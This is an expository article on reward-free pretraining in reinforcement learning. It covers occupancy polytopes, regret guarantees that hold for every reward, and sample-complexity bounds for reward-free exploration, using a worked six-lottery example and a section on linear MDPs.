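# What reward-free pretraining guarantees for rewards chosen later

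## Preparing an agent before its reward is known

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Usually the reward function is given from the start, and the agent gathers whatever experience helps it earn reward under that one function.

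In reward-free pretraining, an agent first trains in the environment with no reward signal. Someone supplies a reward function, the downstream reward, only afterwards, and expects the agent to behave well under it. One reason to train this way, given by Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, is that designers often rewrite a reward function by trial and error until the agent does what they intended, and collecting new data after each rewrite is wasteful. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, add that in recommendation systems a user's feedback may come long after the recommendation.

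How well such an agent can do depends on what "ready for any reward" means and on what the agent keeps from pretraining, which may be a dataset, a handful of policies, or a learned function that turns rewards into policies. The same geometry underlies all of these cases.

### An environment with the reward left out

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

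There are two common ways to add up rewards over time. In the finite-horizon convention, an episode lasts H steps and the return is the sum of the H rewards. In the discounted convention, the process runs forever and the reward at time t is multiplied by γᵗ before summing, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. Jin and colleagues and Li and colleagues use a finite horizon, while most of the literature on skills and learned representations uses discounting. The geometry is much the same either way, and the discounted version is shorter to write.

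Removing the reward function r from a Markov decision process (MDP) leaves the rest of the model intact. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) calls what remains a rewardless MDP, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) calls it a controlled Markov process. An agent can learn everything about it before anyone chooses a task.

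Once the reward is known, the agent is judged by its regret, which is the best return any policy could achieve for that reward minus the return the agent gets. A policy with regret of at most ε is ε-optimal. Multiplying a reward function by ten also multiplies every regret by ten, so a guarantee of small regret for every reward requires a fixed reward scale. Jin and colleagues set this scale by keeping each step's reward between 0 and 1.

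### Occupancy: what a policy does, with the reward taken out

The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of discounted time it spends in each state. Written out for a state s, it is

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + …]

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in s at time t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one. With γ = 0.9, the agent's position at time 0 accounts for a tenth of the total, its position at time 1 for 0.09, and so on down. (Some authors, Karwowski and colleagues among them, leave the factor out, which rescales the measure and changes nothing else.) There is also a state-action version, d(s, a), which records the share of time in which the agent is in s and takes a.

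The use of this object lies in one identity:

(1 − γ) × expected return = Σ d(s) r(s)

with the sum running over all states. The right-hand side is an inner product: multiply each state's share of time by its reward, and add. The proof, which Milosevic and Scherf give line by line for the state-action version, takes three moves. Write the expected return as a sum over time steps of discounted expected rewards. Write each expected reward as a sum over states of probability times reward. Then swap the two sums, which is legitimate because bounded rewards with discounting converge. What multiplies r(s) after the swap is d(s), by definition.

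So the identity depends on the environment and the policy only through d, and on the task only through r. An agent can therefore compute a policy's occupancy during pretraining and score that policy by arithmetic once the reward is known. From here on, "return" means the left-hand side of the identity, including the factor 1 − γ, which makes it a weighted average of the rewards.

### The six-lottery example

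A very small environment is enough to try out most of the guarantees. The agent starts in a state where it chooses one of six actions. Each action leads at random to one of three outcomes, A, B or C. The outcomes are absorbing, so the agent stays in the one it reaches whatever it does next. Three of the actions lead to one outcome with probability 0.8 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. The other three lead to two of the outcomes with probability 0.5 each and never to the third.

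Every policy spends the same share of time, 1 − γ, in the starting state, so that state does not affect which policy is better. We therefore ignore it and count only time spent in the outcomes. With γ = 0.9, the first action in the table has a full occupancy of 0.1 for the start and 0.72, 0.09 and 0.09 for the outcomes. Dropping the start and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The occupancy of an action is then its row of probabilities, and a reward function is a list of three numbers, one per outcome.

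| Action | A | B | C | Return for reward (1, 0, 0) | Return for reward (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Favours B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Favours C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Splits A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Splits A and C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Splits B and C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the reward (1, 0, 0), which is positive only for outcome A, the only optimal action is the one that favours A. Under (1, 1, 0), which rewards avoiding C, the only optimal action is the one that splits A and B, because it is the only one that never ends in C. Taking the action that favours A under this second reward would give a regret of 0.1. By symmetry, each of the six actions is the only optimal one for some reward.

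### Why the achievable occupancies form a polytope

An agent in the six-lottery example can also randomise. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between "favours A" and "favours B", it spends on average 0.45 of its time in A, 0.45 in B and 0.1 in C, which is halfway between the two rows. In any environment, an agent with two policies whose occupancies are d₁ and d₂ can achieve λd₁ + (1 − λ)d₂ by following the first policy with probability λ and the second otherwise, choosing at the start of each episode. The set of achievable occupancies is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

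One might object that this agent needs to remember the coin toss, which an ordinary policy cannot do. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, write down a policy without memory that has the same occupancy. In each state s it follows the first policy with probability

λd₁(s) / (λd₁(s) + (1 − λ)d₂(s))

and the second with the remaining probability. In other words it imitates each policy in proportion to how much of the mixed agent's time in s that policy would have accounted for.

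Convex sets can have curved edges, as a disc does. This one has flat sides and finitely many corners, and the reason is a bookkeeping rule that every occupancy must obey:

Σ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ d(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

Here the left-hand sum runs over actions, the right-hand sum runs over all pairs of a previous state and action, and μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The rule equates the time spent in a state with the time from starting there plus the discounted time from arriving there. Milosevic and Scherf derive it by separating the first time step from the rest of the run. Each state has one such equation, linear in d, and the only other requirement is that no share is negative. Because these linear equations and inequalities are finite in number and define a bounded set, that set is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Karwowski and colleagues describe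 the same polytope by its corners, as the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the occupancies of the deterministic policies.

This is the occupancy polytope, which is a hexagon for the six lotteries. The three shares sum to one, so all the points lie in a plane. The six actions are at the corners, with the "favours" and "splits" actions alternating around the edge.

### Every reward has a best vertex, and every vertex has its reward

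Two facts about the corners, or vertices, matter for everything that follows.

Every reward has an optimal policy at a vertex. Any achievable occupancy is a weighted average of vertices. Because return is an inner product, the occupancy's return is the same weighted average of the vertices' returns. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so some vertex does at least as well. In the six-lottery example, randomising therefore never beats the best single action, though it can tie. Under the reward (1, 0.75, 0), the actions "favours A" and "splits A and B" both return 0.875, and so does every mixture of the two. Lowering the middle number makes "favours A" the only optimal action, and raising it a little makes "splits A and B" the only one.

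Conversely, every vertex is the *only* optimum of some reward. Uniqueness matters here because a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) gives a short proof. A vertex lies outside the convex hull of the other vertices, so a flat surface can separate it from all of them. If the reward is the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the vertex, then the vertex scores strictly higher than every other point.

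An agent that must narrow its options before the reward arrives therefore loses nothing, whatever the linear reward, if and only if the options it keeps still reach every vertex. Yang's example is a dispatch terminal with four departure bays and two criteria, say transit time and fuel, whose relative weights become known later. The achievable totals span a rectangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Another total, (1, 2), lies in the middle of the top edge. It can tie for best when the first criterion carries no weight, but it is never the only best total, so the terminal can give it up without loss. Giving up any corner lowers the best achievable reward under some weighting. In the six-lottery example, an agent that forgets any one of the six actions will have regret under some reward.

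*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the vertices of the state-action polytope are exactly the occupancies of deterministic policies. In the state polytope, however, the occupancy of a deterministic policy need not be a vertex. Suppose the example had a seventh action, leading to each outcome with probability one third. Always taking it is a deterministic policy, and a reward for the action itself would make that policy the unique optimum. But if the reward depends only on where the agent ends up, the policy is never the unique optimum, because it lies at the centre of the hexagon. Eysenbach and colleagues note for this reason that searching through all deterministic policies can be wasteful when rewards depend only on states.

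The search would still be long. With 10 states and 4 actions, an agent has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies, and in the worst case each has its own vertex. Eysenbach and colleagues define the vertex discovery problem as finding the smallest set of policies that covers every vertex, and they knew of no tractable algorithm that solves it exactly. Some popular pretraining methods miss some vertices.

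### What the agent can carry out of pretraining

If an agent can't store a policy for every vertex, it has to store something smaller and do some work when the reward arrives. Approaches to reward-free pretraining differ mainly in how much work they leave until then.

Before its reward is known, an agent can collect data and keep either the data or a transition model estimated from it. Jin and colleagues formalize this as a two-phase protocol. In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes and records the states it visits and the actions it takes. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a policy from the recorded data alone, without further interaction with the environment. Most of the computation happens in this second phase, because the agent must solve a full planning problem for every new reward.

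The agent can instead keep policies. It may use them as a repertoire of skills, trying each one under the new reward and keeping the best, or as a starting point for more training. Both uses require further interaction with the environment, or at least a comparison among the stored policies, once the reward is known.

The most ambitious option is to learn a representation that yields policies for new rewards almost directly. This is usually called zero-shot reinforcement learning, which Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, explains as generalising to a new task with zero practice shots. Jeen also sorts reinforcement learning methods by what they distil from experience, which helps explain the design of zero-shot methods. Ordinary model-free methods distil future rewards into a value function or a policy, which is impossible for a reward that does not exist yet. A one-step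 model predicts the next state, so the agent must plan by chaining predictions together. A multi-step model distils the whole future sequence of states, much as an occupancy measure does, so computing value from reward is again close to taking an inner product.

In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) limit the computation that a zero-shot agent may do. They rule out fine-tuning and planning because both create policies that were not already in the representation. For the remaining computation, they propose a reference point called "instant extraction": the computation needed to produce a policy should not grow with the number of policies that the representation encodes. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and the six-lottery example illustrates this. An agent that has memorised the table can take any reward, compute six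 inner products and pick the largest. It does no planning or training, but its search grows with every action added to the table, so it fails the strict standard.

### Three meanings of "ready for any reward"

In any finite environment, every reward has an optimal policy, even without pretraining. Almost no interesting environment has a single policy that is optimal for every reward. For example, the agent that always takes "favours A" has no regret under (1, 0, 0) but a regret of 0.7 under (0, 0, 1). Useful guarantees fall between these two extremes. Under such a guarantee, pretraining produces one object, fixed before the reward is known, and for each reward some procedure turns that object and the reward into a good policy. The literature defines "good" in three ways.

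In reward-free exploration, the guarantee is that the agent will be **near-optimal for all rewards at once**, with some probability because the data are random. A weaker guarantee would be "for each reward, the dataset is good enough with probability 0.99". This allows every possible dataset to be inadequate for one reward in a hundred, so someone who reads the dataset first could choose a bad reward every time. The stronger guarantee is "with probability 0.99, the dataset is good enough for every reward", and choosing the reward after reading the dataset can't raise the chance of failure above 0.01. Jin and colleagues prove a guarantee of the stronger kind, which covers any number of rewards, even if someone chooses them in response to earlier results.

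Li and colleagues distinguish reward-agnostic exploration, which covers a limited number of rewards fixed independently of the data, from reward-free exploration, which covers arbitrarily many rewards, including adversarial ones. In their bounds, reward-free exploration requires more data by a factor equal to the number of states. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers N tasks after a single exploration phase, with a bound that grows only with the logarithm of N. One would expect this growth from dividing a fixed failure probability among N guarantees, and the bound doesn't help when N is infinite.

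The stronger promise is possible because, as Li and colleagues observe, an agent with an accurate model of the transitions can find reliable policies whatever the reward. This follows from the inner product. Suppose that, for every policy, the absolute differences between the estimated and true occupancies sum to at most δ over all states. Then for any reward between 0 and 1, the estimated return is off by at most δ. The estimate can be up to δ too high for the policy that looks best under the model and up to δ too low for the truly best policy, so the regret is at most 2δ whichever of these rewards is chosen. Once the reward is known, the agent still has to plan, which may take a lot of computation but needs no new data.

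Pretraining can give an agent a starting point that minimises its worst-case loss after it adapts to a reward. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this starting point by its occupancy. Once it is chosen, an adversary picks the reward and the agent shifts to a new occupancy. The agent's total loss is its remaining regret plus a penalty for the distance it has moved, given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The rewards need no upper limit in this setting, because a larger reward also makes a longer move worth its penalty.

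When the achievable occupancies lie far apart, even the best starting point can be far from what the agent turns out to need. This meaning of preparation also leaves the most to be done, since the agent must still adapt. Eysenbach and colleagues say that their model of adaptation is idealised. In it, the agent adjusts its occupancy directly, and the model leaves out how the agent would collect the data to do so.

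**Best on average under a reward prior.** The third meaning replaces the adversary with a probability distribution over rewards. Researchers normally test zero-shot agents by averaging their returns over a set of tasks. So in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) looks for the agent that maximises this average under an assumed prior. Maximising average return is the same as minimising average regret, because the best achievable return for each reward does not depend on the agent. Once the reward arrives, the agent only has to compress it into a task vector, a short list of numbers, and run the matching policy.

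The problem is difficult because the agent must compress each reward into a finite task vector. Ollivier remarks that it would be easy with unlimited computation, since one could work out the optimal policy for every reward in advance. With a finite vector, the agent has to treat some different rewards alike, and the prior over rewards determines which of these confusions do little harm to performance.

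An agent that is ε-optimal for all rewards at once has an average regret of at most ε under any prior. But low average regret under one prior does not guarantee low regret for every reward. In the six-lottery example, an agent that keeps only the three "splits" actions has zero average regret under a prior that draws rewards from (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If the reward is instead (1, 0, 0), to which the prior assigned no probability, the agent can get at most 0.5 when 0.8 was available, a regret of 0.3.

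## Collecting enough data to plan for every reward

The main question in reward-free exploration is how many episodes the agent must run, without seeing a reward, before its model of the transitions is accurate enough to plan for any reward. Jin and colleagues gave an algorithm with an upper bound on that number, and proved a lower bound that applies to every algorithm.

Their results use the finite-horizon convention, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, so the return lies between 0 and H. The numerical examples below use 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.2, which is 2% of the largest possible return.

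Acting at random is not enough. Suppose an agent is in a corridor where one of two actions moves it a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. If it picks at random, it makes twenty forward moves in a row about once in a million attempts, so it has to learn how to reach the far end to see what is there.

### Rewarding the agent for reaching one state

Jin and colleagues get the agent to learn this with ordinary reinforcement learning, using rewards that the algorithm makes up for itself:

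1. Pick a state s and a time step h. Set the reward to 1 for being in s at step h and to 0 for everything else. A policy's expected return is then its probability of being in s at step h, so the best policy is the one most likely to get there.
2. Run EULER, a learning algorithm by Zanette and Brunskill (2019), on this reward for N₀ episodes, and keep all N₀ policies that it used along the way. In each of them, replace the action taken in s at step h with a uniformly random one.
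3. Repeat this for every state and every time step, and put all the policies in one pool.
4. Draw a policy at random from the pool, run it for one episode and record what happens. Do this N times. These N episodes are the dataset.
5. When a reward arrives, count how often each action in each state led to each next state at each time step. Use these frequencies as estimated transition probabilities, and plan in the resulting model.

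The last step can use any planning method. Value iteration, for example, works backwards from the end of the episode and exactly finds the best policy in the estimated model. The earlier exploration phase takes the agent to every state it can reach, including harmful ones.

How well does the dataset cover the environment? Suppose the best policy for reaching s at step h gets there with probability m. A random draw from the pool yields a policy trained for that state and step with probability 1/(SH). If N₀ is large enough, such policies get there with probability at least m/2 on average. They then take any given action a with probability 1/A. Multiplying these together, an episode in the dataset takes action a in s at step h with probability at least m/(2SAH). No policy can do so with probability greater than m, so

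Pᵖⁱ(s, a, h) / μ(s, a, h) ≤ 2SAH

where the numerator is the probability that some policy π takes a in s at step h, and μ is the same probability for an episode in the dataset. In the numerical example 2SAH is 8,000. If any policy at all can take an action in a state at a given step with probability 0.8, the dataset does so at least once in 10,000 episodes on average.

The six-lottery example shows why the random action in step 2 matters. Give that environment two time steps, one for the choice and one for the outcome. The policies that are best at reaching A, B and C are the three "favours" actions, so an agent that only learned to reach outcomes might hardly ever try the "splits" actions. But the algorithm also trains policies to reach the starting state at time step 1, which every policy does, and then has them choose among all six actions at random. With four states and two time steps,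 there are eight combinations of state and time step, so each "splits" action appears in at least 1/8 × 1/6 = 1/48 of the episodes, twice the 1/96 that the general condition guarantees.

### Why rarely reachable states don't matter

The condition on visits can't hold for every state. If no policy reaches a state more than once in a million episodes, the agent would need millions of episodes just to see it. Jin and colleagues therefore prove the condition only for δ-significant states. A state is δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ.

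Ignoring the others has little effect on the return, because no policy can gain or lose much in a state it hardly ever reaches. Suppose the agent's model is completely wrong about every insignificant state. At each time step there are at most S such states, the agent is in each with probability below δ, and a mistake there changes the return by at most H. Over H steps, the total error is at most H²Sδ. Jin and colleagues set δ = ε/(2SH²), so this bound equals ε/2. In the numerical example, δ is 1 in 100,000, and the states below that threshold can change the return by at most 0.1 out of a possible 10.

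When δ is small, learning to reach the states that remain can take many episodes. EULER suits this task because its error shrinks when the best achievable return is small. For a state that the best policy reaches with probability m, the main part of the error is about √(SAHm/N₀). Bringing that below m/2 takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/m. If the error didn't shrink with m, the number would be proportional to 1/m², which is 100,000 times larger when m is 1 in 100,000.

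### Why one dataset serves every reward

Fix a reward. Write V(π) for the true return of a policy π and V̂(π) for its return in the estimated model. Let π\* be the truly best policy and π̂ the one that the planner finds. The regret of π̂ splits into three terms:

V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V̂(π\*)] + [V̂(π\*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The outer terms, called evaluation errors, are the differences between a policy's return in the model and its true return, which the earlier argument about accurate models covered. The middle term adds at most ε if the planner comes within ε of the best return in the model. If the evaluation errors are also at most ε for every policy, the regret is at most 3ε. To keep the regret within ε, an agent can use ε/3 in place of ε from the start, which changes only the constants.

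So the proof has to show that the model estimates the value of every policy accurately under every reward. The error at each step is the difference between the expected value of the next state under the model and under the true dynamics. The sum of these one-step errors, averaged over the states the policy visits in the real environment, bounds the total error in the policy's estimated value.

The reward enters each one-step error only through the value function, which assigns each next state a number between 0 and H. Jin and colleagues bound the error for *all* such functions at once. They round the possible functions and action choices to a fine grid. The number of cases on the grid is exponential in S, but the bound on the squared error grows only with the logarithm of that number, which is roughly S. The squared one-step error, averaged over the states in the dataset, is then about H²S/N.

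A policy may visit significant states more often than they appear in the dataset, but at most 2SAH times as often. The squared error along any policy's path is therefore at most about 2SAH × H²S/N. Taking the square root and summing over H steps gives an evaluation error of order √(S²AH⁵/N), which falls to ε when N is of order S²AH⁵/ε².

Because this bound holds for all rewards at once, it also covers any reward that someone revises after watching the agent behave.

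### The number of episodes

The full bound of Jin and colleagues, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε

People usually quote the part with ε², which is the larger one when ε is small enough. In the numerical example, that part is 10¹¹ episodes, while the other part, which covers learning how to reach the states, is 2 × 10¹⁶. The second part stays larger until ε drops below 1/(S²H²), which is one in a million here. For any accuracy that someone would want in an environment of this size, the usual summary therefore leaves out most of the required episodes.

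Earlier methods had even worse guarantees. Jin and colleagues adapted R-max, an older algorithm that sends the agent to states it has not yet visited often enough, and got a bound of order H¹¹S²A/ε³. Hazan and co-authors (2018) looked for a single policy that spreads its time as evenly as possible over the states. A good enough version of such a policy would also cover the environment, but Jin and colleagues calculate that the data required grow with the fifth power of S, though they add that a sharper analysis might improve on this.

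### Why covering every reward costs more than covering one

A single known reward requires on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes when transitions are the same at every step, which is 10⁶ in the numerical example. Jin and colleagues prove that covering every reward requires at least S²AH²/ε² episodes with any algorithm, or 10⁸ in the example. This is larger by a factor of S, the number of states.

To plan for one reward, the agent only needs to estimate an average, but to be safe against every reward, it has to learn the probability of each outcome. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 outcomes with equal probability, and the agent tries it 100 times. For any reward between 0 and 1 that is fixed in advance, the average over these tries is a decent estimate of the expected value, with a standard error of at most 0.05. But about 37 of the outcomes will never have come up. If the reward is instead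 chosen afterward to be 1 on exactly those outcomes and 0 on the rest, its true expected value is about 0.37, while the agent's estimate is 0.

In the six-lottery example, suppose the agent knows everything except the probabilities and wants a regret of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence. Estimating every action's return to within 0.05 is enough. For one reward fixed in advance, this takes about 960 tries of each action by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its mean. To plan for every reward, the agent must estimate the probability of every group of outcomes this accurately, because the largest error for any reward between 0 and 1 occurs when the reward is 1 on the worst-estimated group and 0 elsewhere. With three outcomes, that means three probabilities per action (those of A, B and C, since the others follow), and the number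 of tries rises only to about 1,180. With 100 outcomes, there are about 2⁹⁹ groups, and the agent needs about 14,700 tries of each action. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, and so roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes.

This count shows only that one way of learning the probabilities needs a lot of data. To rule out more efficient ways, Jin and colleagues construct environments in which any successful algorithm can be used to recover the probabilities.

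They start with an enlarged version of the lotteries, in which each action leads to one of 2n outcomes. The outcomes are nearly equally likely, but for each action, half are slightly more likely than average and half slightly less. The agent doesn't know which outcomes are more likely. Each action has a list of candidate patterns whose length grows exponentially with n, and any two patterns agree on only about half of the outcomes.

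Rewards can then be used to test whether an action has a candidate pattern. Each test reward is higher for outcomes that the candidate pattern makes likelier, with a smaller adjustment based on a candidate pattern for another action. A near-optimal policy chooses the action more than half the time under all of these rewards if and only if the action has the candidate pattern. Anyone who submits all the test rewards can therefore work out every action's pattern from the resulting policies.

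But identifying one pattern among exponentially many takes information proportional to n, and each try of an action provides only about ε² of information because the patterns shift the probabilities so little. The agent must therefore try each action about n/ε² times, for a total of about nA/ε² episodes.

The remaining factors come from a larger environment. A tree of known, deterministic moves leads to n rooms, each with its own set of A unknown patterns. The reward includes a bonus for being in one particular room, so a near-optimal policy must go there and choose well. Each episode passes through only one room, so the agent needs nA/ε² samples for each room separately. The agent also stays in its final outcome for most of the H steps, so a wrong choice loses about H times as much reward. To keep its regret below ε, the agent must know the patterns H times more precisely, which takes H²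 times as much data. Since n is proportional to S, the total is of order S²AH²/ε².

### Exploring where the model is still uncertain

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues gives every state and step the same N₀ episodes, however easy that state is to reach. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, instead have the agent keep track of how wrong its model could still be and go where the uncertainty is greatest. They call the algorithm RF-UCRL. For each state, action and step it computes a bound E on the evaluation error, working backwards from the end of the episode:

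E(s, a, h) = min { H − h, (H − h) √(2β/n) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) max E(s′, b, h + 1) }

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken a in s at step h, and P̂ is the estimated probability of each next state s′ at that step. The sum runs over s′ and the maximum over the next action b. The square-root term is the error from having tried a in s only n times. The sum adds the errors the agent might meet later in the episode. The quantity β sets the confidence level and is roughly S times a logarithm, because it must cover errors in a whole distribution over S next states.

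This formula doesn't include a reward, and Kaufmann and colleagues prove that, with high probability, E bounds the evaluation error for every policy and every reward. The agent always takes the action with the largest E, and stops exploring when E at the start of the episode falls to ε/2. At that point, every policy's value in the model is within ε/2 of its true value, so planning in the model gives a regret of at most ε for any reward. The method is similar to one Fiechter published in 1994 for learning under a single reward.

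If p is the allowed probability of failure, RF-UCRL needs on the order of (SAH⁴/ε²)(log(1/p) + S) episodes, up to further logarithms. In the numerical example, S²AH⁴/ε² is 10¹⁰, a tenth of the corresponding part of the earlier bound, and this bound has no second, larger part. Kaufmann and colleagues also state their constants, which Jin and colleagues do not. Including the constants and logarithms, with p = 0.1, gives a bound of about 5 × 10¹⁴ episodes. Figures such as 10¹⁰ are therefore useful for comparing bounds but are a poor guide to how long a real run would take. A real run can also end well before the bound, since the agent stops as soon as its estimate of the error is small enough.

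Kaufmann and colleagues tried the algorithm on a chain of 31 states. The agent starts in the middle and can move left or right for 20 steps, with a 10% chance of going the wrong way each time. The only reward is at the right-hand end. The comparison included an agent that acted at random, one that could sample any state and action directly without travelling there, and one that saw the reward while exploring.

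The random agent failed to reach either end of the chain. RF-UCRL explored the whole chain, and its estimate of the best achievable return improved almost as fast as that of the agent that could sample anywhere. The agent that saw the reward did best. It concentrated on the rewarded side and needed far fewer samples before it could stop. This was a small test with one reward, but it shows that preparing for every reward can take extra samples, since RF-UCRL spent half its effort on the unrewarded side.

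### When there is only a list of rewards to cover

The proof that the S² factor is unavoidable relies on exponentially many test rewards. Jin and colleagues left open whether a smaller set, fixed in advance but hidden from the agent while it explores, would require fewer episodes. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* shows that on the order of H⁵SA log N/ε² episodes are enough for N such rewards, with a single factor of S. With 100 states, log N doesn't reach S until N is about 10⁴³, which is enough rewards for the kind of test that the lower bound uses.

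Li and colleagues reduced the dependence on the horizon from H⁵ to H³, for any number of fixed rewards up to a polynomial in S, A and H. Their algorithm works forward through the episode. At each step it estimates how often every policy would visit each state, and uses those estimates to choose a mixture of policies for collecting data about the next step. Once it has estimates for all steps, it computes a final mixture and uses it to collect the main dataset.

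To choose a mixture, the algorithm maximises the sum of the logarithms of the visit probabilities over all states and actions. A logarithm falls steeply near zero, so neglecting any state or action that the agent could have visited is costly. At the maximum, shifting a little weight from the mixture to some policy π can't increase the sum, and from this it follows that

Σ [visit probability under π / visit probability under the mixture] ≤ HSA

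for every policy π, where the sum runs over all states, actions and steps. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the underlying result in 1960. In the six-lottery example the best mixture tries all six actions equally often. A policy that always takes one action then has a ratio of 6 for that action and 0 for the others, so at the step where the agent chooses, the ratios add up to 6, the number of actions. The condition of Jin and colleagues is much looser, since it lets the ratio for a *single* state, action and step be as large as 2SAH.

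The resulting bound for a fixed list of rewards is of order H³SA/ε² episodes. This is optimal up to logarithmic factors, because even a single reward known from the start requires that many when transitions can change from step to step. In this setting, hiding a moderate number of fixed rewards until after exploration therefore adds almost nothing to the data needed. The same algorithm covers every reward with H³S²A/ε² episodes. Li and colleagues report that RF-Express, an algorithm by Ménard and co-authors (2021), had already achieved that rate.

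These rates apply only to extremely large datasets. The theorems of Li and colleagues also require enough episodes to estimate which states policies reach, and their conditions can't all hold unless the main dataset has at least about (HSA)⁷ episodes, which is about 10²⁵ in the numerical example. The result establishes how the required number of episodes grows as ε shrinks towards zero, but RF-UCRL has the more useful guarantee for an agent that needs moderate accuracy.

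The table compares the leading terms and omits constants, logarithms and minimum dataset sizes. The third column shows whether each result allows transition probabilities to change between time steps. If they can change, the agent has H times as many of them to learn.

| Result | Rewards covered | Changing transitions | Episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known reward | One | No | SAH²/ε² | 10⁶ |
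| Li and colleagues | Fixed list | Yes | SAH³/ε² | 10⁷ |
| Task-agnostic exploration | N fixed | Yes | SAH⁵ log N/ε² | 10⁹ × log N |
| Jin and colleagues, lower bound | All | Not needed | S²AH²/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | All | No | S²AH³/ε² | 10⁹ |
| RF-Express; Li and colleagues | All | Yes | S²AH³/ε² | 10⁹ |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | All | Yes | S²AH⁴/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
| Jin and colleagues | All | Yes | S²AH⁵/ε² | 10¹¹ |

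When transitions stay the same at every step, the lower bound has been matched. According to Li and colleagues, Zhang and co-authors (2021) achieved S²AH²/ε² in that case, after adjusting for a different reward scale. When transitions can change between steps, the best algorithms still exceed the proven lower bound by a factor of H. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Li and colleagues say it is widely conjectured that this lower bound can be raised to S²AH³/ε². If so, exploring for every reward will always take about S times as much data as exploring for one, whether or not transitions change, and collecting that much data will be infeasible wherever there are too many states to visit one by one.

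## Reward-free exploration when there are too many states to count

Bounds on reward-free exploration that grow with the number of states are too large to be useful for an agent that sees through a camera. Even a 10-by-10 picture with only black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. If each picture is a state, S² is about 10⁶⁰. A robot arm whose joint angles are real numbers has infinitely many states. An agent in either setting almost never sees the same state twice, so it can't count how often an action leads from one state to another.

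An agent with too many states to visit can still apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, but this requires an assumption about which states are similar. The assumption replaces the number of states in the bound with a smaller number, often the number d of features that describe a state and action. This doesn't contradict the tabular lower bound, because that bound concerns the hardest environments with S states, which the assumption rules out.

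### Transitions that are linear in known features

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a known function φ describes each state and action by d numbers, and

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · η

where the dot is an inner product. The lists μ(s′) and η also have d entries each, but the agent doesn't know them, and they may differ between time steps. For any function V that assigns a value to the next state, it follows that

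Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = φ(s, a) · w, where w = Σ μ(s′) V(s′)

So whatever the value function is, the agent has only d numbers to estimate at each time step. It can estimate them by least squares, using data from whichever states it visited.

Three features are enough for the six lotteries. The three "favours" actions can have the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and "splits A and B" can have (4/7, 4/7, −1/7). The outcome probabilities of "splits A and B" are then 4/7 of the first action's, plus 4/7 of the second's, minus 1/7 of the third's, or 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With similar features for the other two "splits" actions, an agent that knows the features but none of the probabilities can learn about all six actions by trying three, though whoever chose the features had to know how the actions relate to each other.

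To decide where to explore, the agent of Wang and colleagues computes a bonus for each state and action:

u(s, a) = min { β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), H }

Here φ means φ(s, a), β is of order dH, and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all earlier visits at that time step. If each state-action pair had its own feature, the square root would be 1/√(1 + n) after n visits to that pair, so the bonus generalises one based on visit counts. In the lottery example, after 99 tries of each "favours" action, the square root is 0.1 for those actions and 0.08 for "splits A and B", which the agent has never tried.

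In each exploration episode, the agent plans with u/H as its reward, runs the resulting policy and updates the bonus. When the real reward arrives, the agent plans once more with the same data, adding the bonus to its estimates to make them optimistic.

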